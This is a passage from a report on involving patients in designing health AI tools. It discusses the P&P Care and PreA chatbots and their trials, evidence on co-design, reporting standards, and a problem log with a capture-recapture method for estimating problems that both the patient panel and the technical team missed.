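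The researchers gave each participant a $20 gift card and changed only a prototype. But the patient was fictitious, none of the 14 clinicians used the tool at work, and no patients took part. A patient might have asked whether her doctor would tell her that software had predicted she would give up on treatment. Jacobs and colleagues planned to design later versions with patients, but no trial of the tool in a clinic appears to have followed. Krzysztof Gajos, one of the researchers, later worked on *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which is about decision support for medical emergencies.

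### P&P Care: from Beijing workshops to mountain villages

P&P Care is a Chinese chatbot for people who have trouble seeing a primary care doctor. It asks patients about their symptoms and circumstances, suggests one to three possible diagnoses, and recommends tests. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, describe how they designed it with 12 patients, eight caregivers and 16 community health workers, all from Beijing. Throughout, community members took the part of researchers or designers, and researchers took the part of patients. The work had four phases:

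1. **Understanding the context** (September and October 2024). Participants tried three existing Chinese health chatbots. They had trouble starting a conversation, correcting the chatbot's mistakes, steering the discussion and controlling how long it took. Acting as researchers, they defined the main problems, while researchers pretended to be users and struggled with the jargon.
2. **Creating the prototype.** Community members acted as designers and asked for simple language and short videos. Engineers played elderly patients who found it hard to describe their symptoms.
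3. **Testing and refining.** Community members helped to decide how to score a consultation. They suggested, for example, that its length should match what the patient expected. The team also ran the chatbot with 1,200 simulated patients.
4. **Trying it in practice.** A pilot with 20 patients in Beijing showed that many older people and people with limited literacy preferred to speak, so the team added speech recognition. A second pilot, in January and February 2025, involved 50 patients in ten other provinces.

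Role exchange and discussion helped with conversations with the chatbot. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* describes an older woman who was less afraid of the AI being wrong than of not knowing how to begin. The researchers made a short video on starting a conversation, which became part of a set of lessons people could watch before using the chatbot.

The second pilot revealed a different problem. In mountainous parts of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four of the ten patients (40%) completed their consultations, because the internet was too slow and unstable. With so few patients, the true completion rate could have been anywhere from about 12% to 74%, but six failures in ten were reason enough to redesign the system.

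The engineers made four changes. The chatbot now gives shorter answers and uses less of the earlier conversation when the connection is slow. It stores some material on the phone so that people can use parts of the chatbot offline. It waits longer before giving up on a reply, and it sends text first. The team then simulated a connection that lost 60% of data packets and, every ten seconds, had a one-in-five chance of dropping. With all four changes, 98.43% of consultations finished.

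### Did the workshops reveal the connection problem?

The connection problem seems to have come up in the workshops only in general terms. Li and colleagues list infrastructure among the subjects of the first phase, but the specific difficulties they report from that phase all concern the conversation. In a later account, the team writes that existing chatbots were built assuming fast internet, and calls the connection a "community-identified barrier". But the team also describes the failure in the mountains as a roadblock it hit during the pilot, and the four engineering changes came afterwards.

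The workshops couldn't reveal the problem of lost connections because all the community members were from Beijing, and engineers playing villagers there were still using the city's internet. The simulated patients couldn't reveal it either. Li and colleagues designed them to hesitate and describe symptoms vaguely, but don't mention simulating lost connections. Simulation became useful only after the pilot, when the team knew what to simulate.

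One community health worker from a mountain village might have raised the issue in the first workshop, so the failure counts against the choice of participants as much as against workshops. It also supports involving patients in pilots, although anyone could have seen without co-design that six people out of ten hadn't finished.

The redesign probably worked outside the laboratory too. In the trial that followed, 31 of the 2,202 participants (1.4%) dropped out because of network problems. The share was 1.48% in the western provinces, which include Sichuan and Chongqing. Li and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the mountains. Local teams also helped run the trial, so someone alone at home might have more trouble.

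### What the trial compared

The trial took place in 11 provinces in March 2025, and the researchers analysed results from 2,113 people. Everyone used the same co-designed chatbot. Half watched the lessons first, and the others only thought about their symptoms and conditions beforehand. The trial tested the lessons but not co-design, because no group used a chatbot that engineers had designed alone.

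The main outcome was how well people understood their own health needs, which assessors judged from the conversations without knowing who had watched the lessons. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without them. The difference is substantial, but the higher score is still below the 3.5 that the team had targeted during testing. The two groups rated their own understanding about equally. Rural participants gained less from the lessons than urban ones (0.53 points against 0.73), although the team had designed P&P Care for places with few doctors. The trial didn't measure whether anyone's health improved.

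Patients helped create the lessons through the workshops. The trial shows that these lessons were useful, but not whether a teacher working alone would have produced equally good ones.

Li and colleagues wanted to compare the chatbot with ordinary care, but there were too few doctors, and the available ones didn't want researchers to record them. They instead collected 110 conversations from clinics and 110 from a telemedicine site. Clinicians scored the chatbot's diagnoses at 4.13 out of 5 when patients had watched the lessons, compared with 2.86 for the clinics and 2.30 for telemedicine. These patients were not randomly assigned, and the raters could easily have told the conversations apart. In 39% of the clinic visits, the doctor also examined the patient. The chatbot can't do this, and a transcript barely shows it.

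### High adoption by staff, and a fear among mothers

Mismatches can also appear after a tool launches, and usage figures are an obvious place to look for them. *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings* (2025) describes how a small hospital in Wisconsin introduced an AI tool that searches and summarises patients' records. Its corresponding author, Laura Vardoulakis of Google, had also worked on the Thai study. This time the researchers observed 21 staff before the launch. They also gave three people 12 realistic tasks using the tool and found that users needed an introduction to how it organised information.

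After three months, 163 of the 176 staff with access (93%) had opened the tool at least once. They had made a little over 4,000 searches in total, or about two per user per week. Among the 19 people who rated their satisfaction both before and after the launch, the number satisfied rose from two to 15.

The tool evidently suited many staff, and the preparation took little of their time. The study can't show how much the preparation helped, because no similar hospital launched the tool without it. Google paid for the research, and most of its authors work there. The study also covered only staff, so it offers no evidence about whether patients noticed any difference, such as doctors looking more at them or more at the screen.

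Interviews can reveal mismatches that usage figures would miss. For *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 patients, eight health professionals and eight developers about a tool that estimates the risk of depression after childbirth. According to Columbia Nursing's *Inside AI in Patient Care* (2026), one patient worried that a high score could lead to a visit from child protection officers. Patients wanted a professional to interpret the results, health professionals described how missing data could bias predictions, and developers felt responsible for accuracy and fairness.

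Mothers' fear of child protection matters even if no hospital has ever passed on such a score. A mother who expects to lose her child may play down her symptoms, so some of the people the tool is meant to identify will give false answers. Developers who had drawn the path as "score, nurse, treatment" would have missed this problem. A hospital could tell mothers who sees the score and what those people can do with it, and ask whether they believe this.

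The interviews can't show how many mothers feel this way or whether they would hide anything. A hospital could find out more by offering some mothers a confidential interview after the routine screening and comparing their answers in the two.

### Which method finds what

| Method | Earliest useful moment | What it found in these projects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops and interviews | Before anything exists | Scores with no next step, trouble starting a conversation, fear of child protection | Conditions that none of the participants live with, and facts that only the developers know |
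| Observation | Before installation, to see current care, and again afterwards | Bad light, hurried nurses, slow uploads | Steps at home, and anything people do differently when someone is watching |
| Simulation | As soon as a version works | Whether a redesigned chatbot copes with a poor connection | Any fault that nobody thought to include |
| Pilot | When the tool is safe enough to try on a few people | Six of ten mountain patients unable to finish, a preference for speaking | Rare problems, and those that appear only when many people use the tool |

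Workshops take place early, when the design is still easy to change, and participants can draw on years of experience, as Stanford's patients reportedly did when they raised overnight blood draws. But people can only guess how they would behave with a tool they haven't used. Pilots show how they actually behave, though by then the team has spent most of its budget and may be reluctant to change much. In the Thai project, patients had already made unnecessary journeys by the time the problem was found.

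Finding a workflow mismatch in a pilot takes far fewer people than finding unequal error rates in an audit. If a problem stops one patient in five, a pilot with ten patients has an 89% chance of including at least one person it affects, and that person can usually say what went wrong. For a problem that stops one in 20, the chance falls to 40%. These figures assume that the pilot's patients resemble the people who will use the tool. All 20 patients in P&P Care's first pilot were in Beijing, so even a pilot with 200 patients there would have revealed little about internet connections in the mountains.

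The team should therefore run its first pilot where the path looks weakest, perhaps the clinic with the oldest camera or the village with the worst signal. If the tool works there, it will probably work elsewhere. Someone should be ready to provide ordinary care to anyone the tool fails. The team should also phone everyone who drops out, because people who finish are least likely to know what went wrong.

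The team should also agree beforehand on which results would stop the pilot. For the no-show predictor, the pilot might stop if clerks reach fewer than half of the patients on their list, or if any patient who asks for an interpreter doesn't get one. Patients and caregivers should help set these limits, since they bear the consequences if the pilot continues too long.

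## Whether co-design produces a different or better system

Patients and caregivers can make a pilot safer, but a hospital paying for months of workshops will also want to know whether the workshops produce a better tool than engineers would build alone. The obvious test is to compare a version built with patients to one built without them, but hardly anyone appears to have done this for health AI. The closest attempt involves PreA, a Chinese chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist.

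### How participants shaped PreA

Many people in China go straight to a large hospital without seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist often knows nothing about them in advance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PreA, a chatbot built to give specialists this information beforehand. PreA asks patients about their symptoms and medical history by voice or text. It then lists one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, suggests tests, and writes a referral report for the specialist. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

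The first round of co-design involved 120 patients and caregivers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 physicians from 11 provinces. They tried to provoke harmful or biased answers, and the engineers revised the chatbot's instructions in response. In the second round, the team ran PreA with simulated patients who had the communication problems participants had described.

Participants' comments shaped some features of the finished chatbot. It aims for eight to ten exchanges because participants wanted it to be quick. Primary care doctors suggested which questions were most worth asking, and this roughly halved the conversation in pilot tests, to under four minutes. The workshops also showed that ordinary medical notes often leave out a patient's other illnesses, so the referral report includes them.

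Co-design therefore influenced the system, though an engineer who had spent a day in one of these hospitals might have made some of the same choices. Less obviously, it also raised a concern about the training data. The team had planned to train the model on recorded conversations between local doctors and patients, so that it would learn how people there talk about their health. A community health worker warned that by training AI on old conversations, "you will just teach it our old problems", the team recalls in a blog post, *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*.

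### Testing the health worker's warning

To test this, the team collected recordings of 515 primary care consultations from the 11 provinces. The average consultation lasted about one and a half to four minutes, depending on the province. They then fine-tuned PreA on the transcripts, meaning they trained the model further to imitate the transcripts.

Both versions interviewed 300 simulated patients that the team had not used during development. Experts rated the referral reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had written them. The untuned version scored 4.56 for history-taking, 4.67 for diagnosis and 4.23 for its choice of tests. The tuned version scored 3.86, 2.47 and 2.21. It gave no diagnosis in 90 of the 300 cases (30%) and failed to suggest tests the patient needed in 118 (39%). It also copied the doctors' unfriendly tone.

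The health worker was right that training on these conversations would make the chatbot worse, but poor care may not have been the only reason. For example, the tuned version often left out the patient's age and sex, which a doctor who can see the patient rarely needs to ask about. Doctors also examine people without saying what they find. A model that learns only from the transcript may copy omissions that did no harm in the clinic. Tao and colleagues mention unspoken physical examinations among the problems with the raw data, and local members of the team corrected the transcripts before the tuning.

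Data scientists could also have given this warning. The paper cites earlier research on the danger of training medical AI on biased records, including the study of the algorithm that predicted cost. The health worker added knowledge of these particular clinics while the team could still change its plan.

### What the two versions had in common

The team's blog post and paper describe this experiment differently, which affects what it can show. According to the blog post, the team made two versions of PreA from the same base model, one through co-design and the other through fine-tuning on local dialogues. This sounds like a comparison between a chatbot made with patients and one made without them. In the paper's abstract, however, the version that performed worse is the same model "with additional fine-tuning on local dialogues", which suggests that it was also co-designed.

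The rest of the paper shows that both versions were co-designed and only the second was also fine-tuned on the dialogues. In the methods section, Tao and colleagues explain that they created the second version by fine-tuning the PreA model, and a figure caption describes it as "the same co-designed base model further fine-tuned" on the dialogues.

The table sets out the scores for diagnosis, along with the two versions that the team would have needed to measure the effect of co-design:

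| Who wrote the chatbot's instructions | Not tuned | Tuned on local dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers working with patients and staff | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Engineers alone | Not tested | Not tested |

The difference between the two scores is the effect of tuning. Measuring the effect of co-design would require filling in the bottom row and comparing it with the top one. Suppose engineers working alone had written a page of instructions for GPT-4o mini. If their version had scored 4.6, co-design would have added almost nothing, but if it had scored 3.0, co-design would have added a great deal. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases because it didn't test a version made without co-design.

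The best defence of the team's interpretation is that tuning partly undid the co-design. Tao and colleagues explain that the model tended to follow habits learned from the dialogues when these conflicted with the co-designed instructions. The tuned version may therefore have behaved much like a chatbot that patients had never influenced. But it had also learned from the dialogues to be brief and to skip diagnoses, which an ordinary chatbot without co-design would not have done. The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from losing the patients' instructions and how much from learning the doctors' habits.

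So the result is evidence against tuning a chatbot on poor data, but it doesn't show that co-design improves one. Even if the blog post's description had been correct, the experiment would only have shown that co-design works better than a method that makes a chatbot worse.

In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a commentary on the study, the physician Basu calls the comparison "hypothesis-generating" and the least rigorous part of the study. He still treats it as preliminary evidence that co-design can outperform tuning on local data, which is slightly generous.

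The missing comparison would take little extra work, since the 300 simulated patients already exist. In a Google study of another chatbot, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American adults to a chatbot with a structured way of preparing them for an appointment or to one that used the same model with minimal instructions. The 802 participants held 866 conversations, and the structured chatbot brought greater benefits. The group given the chatbot with minimal instructions is roughly the right kind of control, and a team could add a third chatbot with instructions that patients had helped to write.

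Such a study should also ask patients for ratings. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between clinicians' and participants' ratings, so a chatbot that pleases experts, as PreA did, may not be the one patients find most useful.

### The hospital trial

From February to April 2025, Tao and colleagues tested PreA at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned patients in the waiting rooms to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from a staff member, or see the specialist as usual. The analysis covered 2,069 people, about a fifth of them caregivers, and 111 specialists.

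| Average result | PreA alone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialists' rating of the referral report, out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who used the PreA chatbot, and the reduction held across income groups, education levels and both hospitals. People who had help from staff did no better than those who used the chatbot alone. PreA users also rated their doctors as more attentive, despite the shorter visits.

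These results are good evidence about the chatbot, but they can't show whether co-design made it better, because everyone in the trial had either the co-designed PreA or no chatbot. Engineers working alone might have built one that saved just as much time. The trial of P&P Care, run by many of the same researchers, has a similar limitation because both of its groups used a co-designed chatbot.

Co-design did affect how the trial defined success. Tao and colleagues chose consultation length and care coordination as main outcomes partly because participants had identified them as critical in busy hospitals. Participants included patients, doctors and hospital administrators, and it's unclear from the paper which of them cared most about time. A specialist who sees 28 patients in a shift has reason to want shorter visits, while a patient who has travelled for hours for a four-minute conversation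 may want a longer one.

### Basu's objections, and the team's answers

Basu regards the trial as one of the more rigorous of its kind, but he has several objections, the first of which concerns the ratings. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and may have given higher scores because they had received something new. Specialists could also tell which patients had used it, because the report for patients in usual care contained only their age and sex, and almost any real report would look better than that. Basu adds that the paper makes the rise in specialists' ratings, about two points on a five-point scale, sound larger than it is by describing it as a 113% increase.

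Tao and colleagues address the blinding problem in their paper. They say that the ratings agree with visit length, an objective measure, that doctors' notes did not differ between the groups, and that usual-care visits were of normal length for these hospitals. This makes it unlikely that the whole effect was imaginary. But a visit can become shorter without becoming easier for the patient, so the time records can't confirm the patients' ratings.

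Basu also points out that some of the work moved from doctors to patients. According to the paper's figures, patients spent 3.51 minutes with PreA and then 3.14 minutes with the specialist, or 6.65 minutes in total, compared with 4.41 minutes with usual care. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, so they saved roughly a minute per patient, while each patient spent more than two extra minutes.

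For most people this is probably a fair exchange, since patients at these hospitals typically waited about half an hour anyway. It is worse for someone who is in pain or can't read well. Basu worries that poorer patients could end up dealing mainly with software while richer ones keep their time with doctors. Tao and colleagues don't answer this directly, but they argue that the time saved could let hospitals see more people. Specialists in the trial saw 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, but the doctors weren't randomly assigned, and those who agreed to take part may already have been faster.

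The most serious objection is that the trial didn't measure whether the diagnoses were correct or whether anyone came to harm. The researchers compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes in a sample of 576 cases. The diagnoses matched in 67% of cases and differed in no more than 6%. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. A match doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right, because the specialist had read PreA's suggestion first.

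To test whether the chatbot had influenced doctors' notes, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on those who hadn't. It did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. Basu replies that it would be better to observe directly when doctors accept or reject the chatbot's suggestions. But if PreA left no detectable trace in doctors' notes, there is also no sign that it improved their diagnoses. Tao and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask for larger trials with longer follow-up.

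Basu also notes that the team had technical support from Tencent, the company behind WeChat, and is discussing commercial licences for PreA. These commercial ties are a good reason for a different team to run the next trial.

### What patient involvement has changed elsewhere

Researchers have studied patient involvement for much longer in other parts of medicine, and some have compared results with and without it. The best evidence concerns written information. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) pooled seven randomised studies of whether involvement increases enrolment in clinical trials. In nearly all of them, patients or members of the public had helped write or present the information that people received.

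Involvement raised the odds of joining by 16% (95% confidence interval 1% to 34%). If 100 of 1,000 invited people would normally accept, about 114 would accept with involvement, though the true number could be from 101 to 130.

Even this modest effect may not come entirely from involving patients. Most of the projects also made other changes, such as hiring a graphic designer or replacing a leaflet with a video. Only one of the randomised projects involved patients without changing anything else. Gulf War veterans edited the information sheet for a trial of treatments for their illnesses, and their edits made no significant difference to enrolment.

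When Crocker and colleagues added 12 non-randomised studies, involvement roughly tripled the odds of joining if at least one contributor had experience of the illness, as a patient or caregiver, but made almost no difference otherwise. Most of the added studies had a serious risk of bias, so the size of this difference is unreliable, but the finding supports recruiting people with experience of the illness over members of the public in general.

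Two of the non-randomised studies suggest that recruitment depends on the choice of local partner. In Arizona, Catholic churches proposed and helped to run talks on healthy living for Mexican Americans at risk of diabetes, and the talks recruited people far more successfully than the researchers' own methods. In Michigan, churches were less successful than the health system at recruiting African Americans with diabetes. The Michigan researchers suspected that people didn't want others in their congregation to know they were ill.

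Evidence that involvement improves health is rarer. Wiles, Kay and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services*, found 23 randomised trials, all with a moderate or high risk of bias. In four large trials, communities helped develop and deliver care for pregnant women, and fewer newborn babies died, although the mothers' death rate did not fall. The reduction in newborn deaths is the most important benefit in any of these reviews. Other trials confirmed that patients help make information clearer, and there was some evidence that they identify priorities that professionals overlook.

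Reviews of co-design specifically are less encouraging. For *Co-designing care for multimorbidity*, Sumner, Ng and colleagues (2024) screened more than 14,000 reports on care for people with several long-term conditions and kept 13, only two of which measured health or well-being. *The effects of co-designed physical activity interventions in older adults* (2024) pooled trials of exercise programmes and found no statistically significant increase in activity, though the evidence was too poor to rule out a small increase.

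By contrast, 19 of the 21 studies in *The processes and impacts of co-designed health interventions* (2025), which covers Pacific populations, reported positive outcomes. Some of this evidence came from participants' own accounts, and teams are less likely to publish results from a programme that failed.

### How far this carries over to AI

The closest match to an AI tool is software that people use without help from staff. *Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement, Nutrition, and Sleep* (Sandborg, Reese and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 such programmes, mostly apps, websites and text messages for parents of young children. Sixteen of the 24 programmes whose developers reported co-design or other engagement with users showed some evidence of working (67%), as did ten of the other 14 (71%).

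Co-design may still be useful, because with so few programmes the true difference could be anywhere from about 25 percentage points in its favour to 35 against it. Nobody randomly assigned developers to involve users, and some may have done so because they faced a harder problem. Others may have involved users without reporting it. But if co-design reliably turned failing software into successful software, a comparison like this would probably have shown some sign of it.

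The findings on written information should carry over best to AI systems. A hospital has to explain a no-show predictor to patients in a letter, and patients can make that letter clearer whether or not the software uses AI. PreA's co-designers similarly asked for short, simple conversations.

The finding that newborn deaths fell applies much less to AI. The communities in those trials helped deliver the care and could keep adjusting it, while patients who attend two workshops on a sepsis model have no further part in how it works. A closer equivalent in AI would be a patient panel that stays involved after launch and can get things changed.

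None of these reviews measured whether involvement makes software more accurate or finds hidden bias. Better recruitment to trials provides little support for the claim that co-designed AI is fairer, because readers can tell whether a leaflet is clear but can't see a model's unequal error rates.

Research on co-design in digital health doesn't establish whether it produces a better system. *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted* (2024) examined 21 earlier reviews and rated them all as critically low quality. Fewer than half reported how often participants took part or in how many activities. Participants generally enjoyed the process, but that doesn't mean it led to a better product.

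### Money and time

Involving people can cost more or less than not involving them. Crocker and colleagues found only two studies that compared the cost of recruiting each trial participant. Recruiting older people in Vancouver through a contact person at their community centre cost $23 each, compared with $11 for the method without involvement. In an American trial on preventing prostate cancer, women already taking part in another study invited their husbands. This cost $59 per man, compared with $259 through commercial mailing lists.

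Tao and colleagues don't report what PreA's co-design cost. If each of the 209 people in the first round had worked for two hours at the British panel rate of £35 an hour, the payments would have come to £14,630. The staff time needed to recruit people in 11 provinces and turn their comments into changes probably cost far more.

Delay can matter more than money. If a tool would prevent two deaths a month, delaying it three months for workshops would mean six more deaths, unless the workshops prevented at least as many later by making the tool safer or more widely used. Three months would matter much less for a tool that drafts appointment letters. A team can reduce the delay by holding workshops while the hospital negotiates the contract or runs the model silently. Co-design also needn't be slow, since P&P Care went from its first workshops to a trial in about six months.

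Models now change so quickly that some of the work may not last. Basu advises treating PreA's results as specific to the version the team tested. If a hospital moved PreA to a newer model, the request to include a patient's other illnesses would still make sense, but an instruction that corrected some tendency of GPT-4o mini might be unnecessary or even harmful. The hospital could rerun the tests with simulated patients first, and ask real people only about behaviour that had changed.

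### Input that never reaches the developers

Good suggestions don't improve a system unless they reach someone who can change it. AI-Multiply's contributors never got the quality-of-life predictions they asked for, and the questions people in Michigan proposed never appeared on the sample AI label. In the English no-show pilot, patients described their failed attempts to cancel appointments to clerks, who had little power to change an American supplier's model.

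Suggestions can also arrive too late. Tao and colleagues fixed the final version of PreA before enrolling the first patient. This is good practice in a trial, because a tool that changes halfway through is hard to evaluate. But it meant that suggestions from the 1,380 people who used PreA in the trial could not improve the version they were using. A team planning a trial should hold its last workshop early enough for developers to act on the suggestions, and set aside developer time for that work.

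A hospital that buys finished software has less influence over the developers, but before signing, it can have the contract require the supplier to answer each of the patients' requests within a month and to name the person who will do it. The hospital can also act on many requests without the supplier, because it usually controls the letter that explains the tool, the score at which staff make a phone call, and what the caller says. If patients ask for an easier way to cancel an appointment, the hospital can give them a staffed phone number.

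## Keeping a record that shows what participation found

A hospital might open a staffed phone line because patients asked for an easier way to cancel, but report only that "participants raised concerns about communication". Readers can't tell from this whether the clinic already knew it was losing cancellations, whether anyone checked that this was happening, or whether the phone line exists. Many published accounts of participation are just as vague, so readers can use them to answer only the first of the four questions about hidden problems, whether participants raised them.

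### Why a list of themes isn't enough

In *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in which clinical staff, and sometimes patients, helped with AI tools that support medical decisions. They had planned to record the degree of participation in each study but gave up because the studies either didn't report it or described it too loosely to record without guessing.

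Many of the studies reported that participants identified requirements that mattered in practice, but the engineers may already have had some of these on their own lists. Most studies also don't describe explicitly discussing bias with users. Rambach and colleagues point out that papers give a selective account of a project, so such discussions may have taken place without being reported. Readers therefore can't tell whether clinicians had nothing to say about bias or the paper left it out.

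In *The impact of patient engagement on trials and trialists in Ontario, Canada*, the people running clinical trials agreed that patients had improved their research, but several didn't know how to measure the benefit.

Themes are partly a product of coding transcripts, which merges similar remarks. This is useful for writing a checklist but loses track of who said what first. Researchers also have little reason to publish that a patient's worry turned out to be wrong, or that the engineers knew about a problem before the workshop.

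*Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* (Martens, Bakunda and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which a patient partner suggested that whether people take their prescribed medicine could affect a prediction model's accuracy. The researchers hadn't considered this. This brief account shows who raised the point and that it was new to the team. A complete record would also include whether medicine-taking did affect accuracy and what the team did about it.

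### A problem log

The log below has a column for each of these facts. The three entries are invented and concern the no-show predictor.

| Problem | Who raised it | Date and stage | Did the technical team already have it? | Check and result | Decision | Change made | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic records some cancellations as no-shows | A patient | 9 March, local testing | No | Inbox search and phone calls: 60 of 400 patients had tried to cancel | Accepted | Corrected records, staffed cancellation line | £2,100 to check, £900 a month for the line |
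| Clerks ring when people are at work | A caregiver | 9 March, local testing | Partly: it knew that few patients answered, but not why | Call log: patients answered 31% of calls before 5 pm and 58% after | Accepted in part | Evening calls twice a week | £100 to check, £400 a month for overtime |
| The software counts appointments that the hospital cancelled as missed | A patient | 16 March, local testing | No | An analyst traced 150 such appointments: the software counted none as missed | Unfounded | None to the software, one sentence added to the patients' letter | £200 to check |

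The fourth column is the easiest to get wrong because, once a patient has described a problem, an engineer may sincerely believe that the team already knew about it. The technical team should therefore write and date its own list of problems before the first session and give it to someone outside the team. That person can later decide whether two differently worded entries describe the same problem. The problems on the team's list also go in the log, including those that no patient mentioned.

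Unfounded concerns should stay in the log. If the team deletes them, a panel that was right nine times out of 10 will look the same as one that was right nine times out of 50. The third concern was reasonable, since the clinic had recorded other appointments wrongly, and the hospital can now reassure patients with evidence. Finding no errors in 150 appointments makes an error rate above about 2% unlikely, though it doesn't prove that there are no errors. If a group of patients is too small for a useful check, the entry should read "untested".

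The cost column should include the hours staff spent checking and separate these one-off costs from continuing ones. Because a change may not work, someone should repeat the check after six months and add the result to the record. For the first entry, they would take another sample of missed appointments and count the lost cancellations.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Medical journals use reporting standards, which are checklists of what a paper should include, and the main one for patient involvement is GRIPP2. Staniszewska, Brett and colleagues developed it through a Delphi process that began with 143 people (*GRIPP2 reporting checklists*, 2017). It has a 34-item form for studies mainly about involvement and a five-item form for all others. Both forms cover negative as well as positive outcomes, but few workshop reports do.

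Staniszewska and colleagues filled in the short form for their own project, and their answers show how much it leaves unclear. They report that their patient partners and other patient organisations recruited 60 of the 143 participants, which is a definite contribution. They also report that patients highlighted the importance of items on the context and process of involvement. This may well have been decisive, but the form doesn't require researchers to record whether they had already planned to include such items.

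TRIPOD+AI covers studies of models that predict or diagnose illness, including most of the hospital tools that a checklist would examine. Under its item on involvement, authors should give details of any patient and public involvement, from design to dissemination, "or state no involvement". *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) reports that 69% of respondents wanted this item in the second round of the survey, just below the 70% threshold, but the steering group still kept it for discussion. Only three of the 200 respondents listed patient representation or engagement among their fields.

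TRIPOD+AI also recommends reporting a model's performance in key groups of patients. A paper can therefore report a patient panel and a higher error rate for older people without explaining whether the panel prompted the comparison by age.

CHEERS 2022, a reporting standard for studies of costs and benefits, comes closer to covering what changed. In *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement*, Husereau, Drummond and colleagues (2022) ask authors to report "any difference" that involvement made to the study's approach or findings. CONSORT, the standard for randomised trials, gained an item on involvement in 2025, but the item covers only the details of that involvement. In one example in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, though, researchers switched from taking blood from a vein to finger-prick tests after meeting groups of office workers.

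| Standard | How people took part | What difference they made | Whether the team already knew | Whether each problem was real | What involvement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIPP2 long form, Staniszewska and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GRIPP2 short form, Staniszewska and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| CHEERS 2022, Husereau and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
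| TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CONSORT 2025, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* | Yes | No | No | No | No |

None of the five standards covers the two facts that matter most for testing the claim that participation reveals hidden problems. Most of them apply to whole studies and have room for only an item or two on involvement. An author can therefore follow any of them fully and still leave the claim untested.

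*Beyond a buzzword* (2026), on co-design with disabled people, argues that GRIPP2 gives no clear way to report whether a collaboration was authentic or tokenistic. The log's decision column would help a little, because it would be hard to justify confirming 20 problems and changing nothing. Martens and colleagues argue that TRIPOD+AI's wording may lead authors to leave out caregivers and families, but CONSORT's explanation includes them among the people whose involvement authors should report.

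*From process to publication* (2025) reported that co-design in health research had no consensus reporting standard of its own. Weirauch, Mainz and colleagues soon published one for digital health tools, ParDE-DHI, in *Consensus-based reporting guideline for participatory development and evaluation of digital health interventions* (2026). Its 68 items include the context and level of participation and the method of evaluation. Reporting the level of participation will spare future reviewers from having to guess it, which Rambach and colleagues tried and failed to do. Work on the guideline began with 66 experts from 23 countries, four-fifths of them from health-related science, and ten remained for the final workshop. The gap seems to persist outside digital health, since *Methodological progress note* (2026) still finds no guideline for research co-produced with patients and others. It asks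 authors to report when, and how far, each partner influenced decisions.

A reporting standard helps only if authors follow it. Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues (2025) found in *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* that none of 45 recent papers on machine learning in cancer met TRIPOD+AI's item on involvement. They call this a complete absence of involvement, but their scoring put "no" and "not reported" in the same category. In *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*, on lung disease, one study in 13 reported involvement. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, on breast cancer reports, covers nine studies, eight of which didn't mention involvement.

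Journals can change this by requiring such reporting. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, only an estimated 0–5% of trial reports mention patient involvement where journals don't require it. In the BMJ's journals, which require it, about 80% of reports on trials in chronic conditions had a section on patient involvement, and about 40% of those sections described actual involvement. Journals could just as easily ask for the problem log to be submitted as a supplement.

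### Estimating what both reviews missed

A log that covers both the panel and the technical team can also help estimate how many problems neither has found. Suppose the panel finds 12 real problems, the technical team finds 20, and four are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 20 − 4 = 28 problems.

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, the technical review's 20 problems are the marked fish. The panel found four of them, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all the problems, then its 12 are a fifth of the total:

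12 × 20 / 4 = 60

That would leave 32 problems that nobody has found.

The calculation assumes that the two reviews are independent, meaning that the panel is just as likely to find a problem the technical team found as one the team missed. This is rarely true, because hospitals invite patients so that they will notice different things. The next table shows a tool with 40 problems, half in the workflow and half in the statistics. The panel is better at finding the workflow problems, and the technical team is better at finding the statistical ones.

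| Kind of problem | Actual number | Found by panel | Found by technical team | Found by both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Statistical | 20 | 2 | 15 | 1.5 |
| All | 40 | 12 | 20 | 4 |

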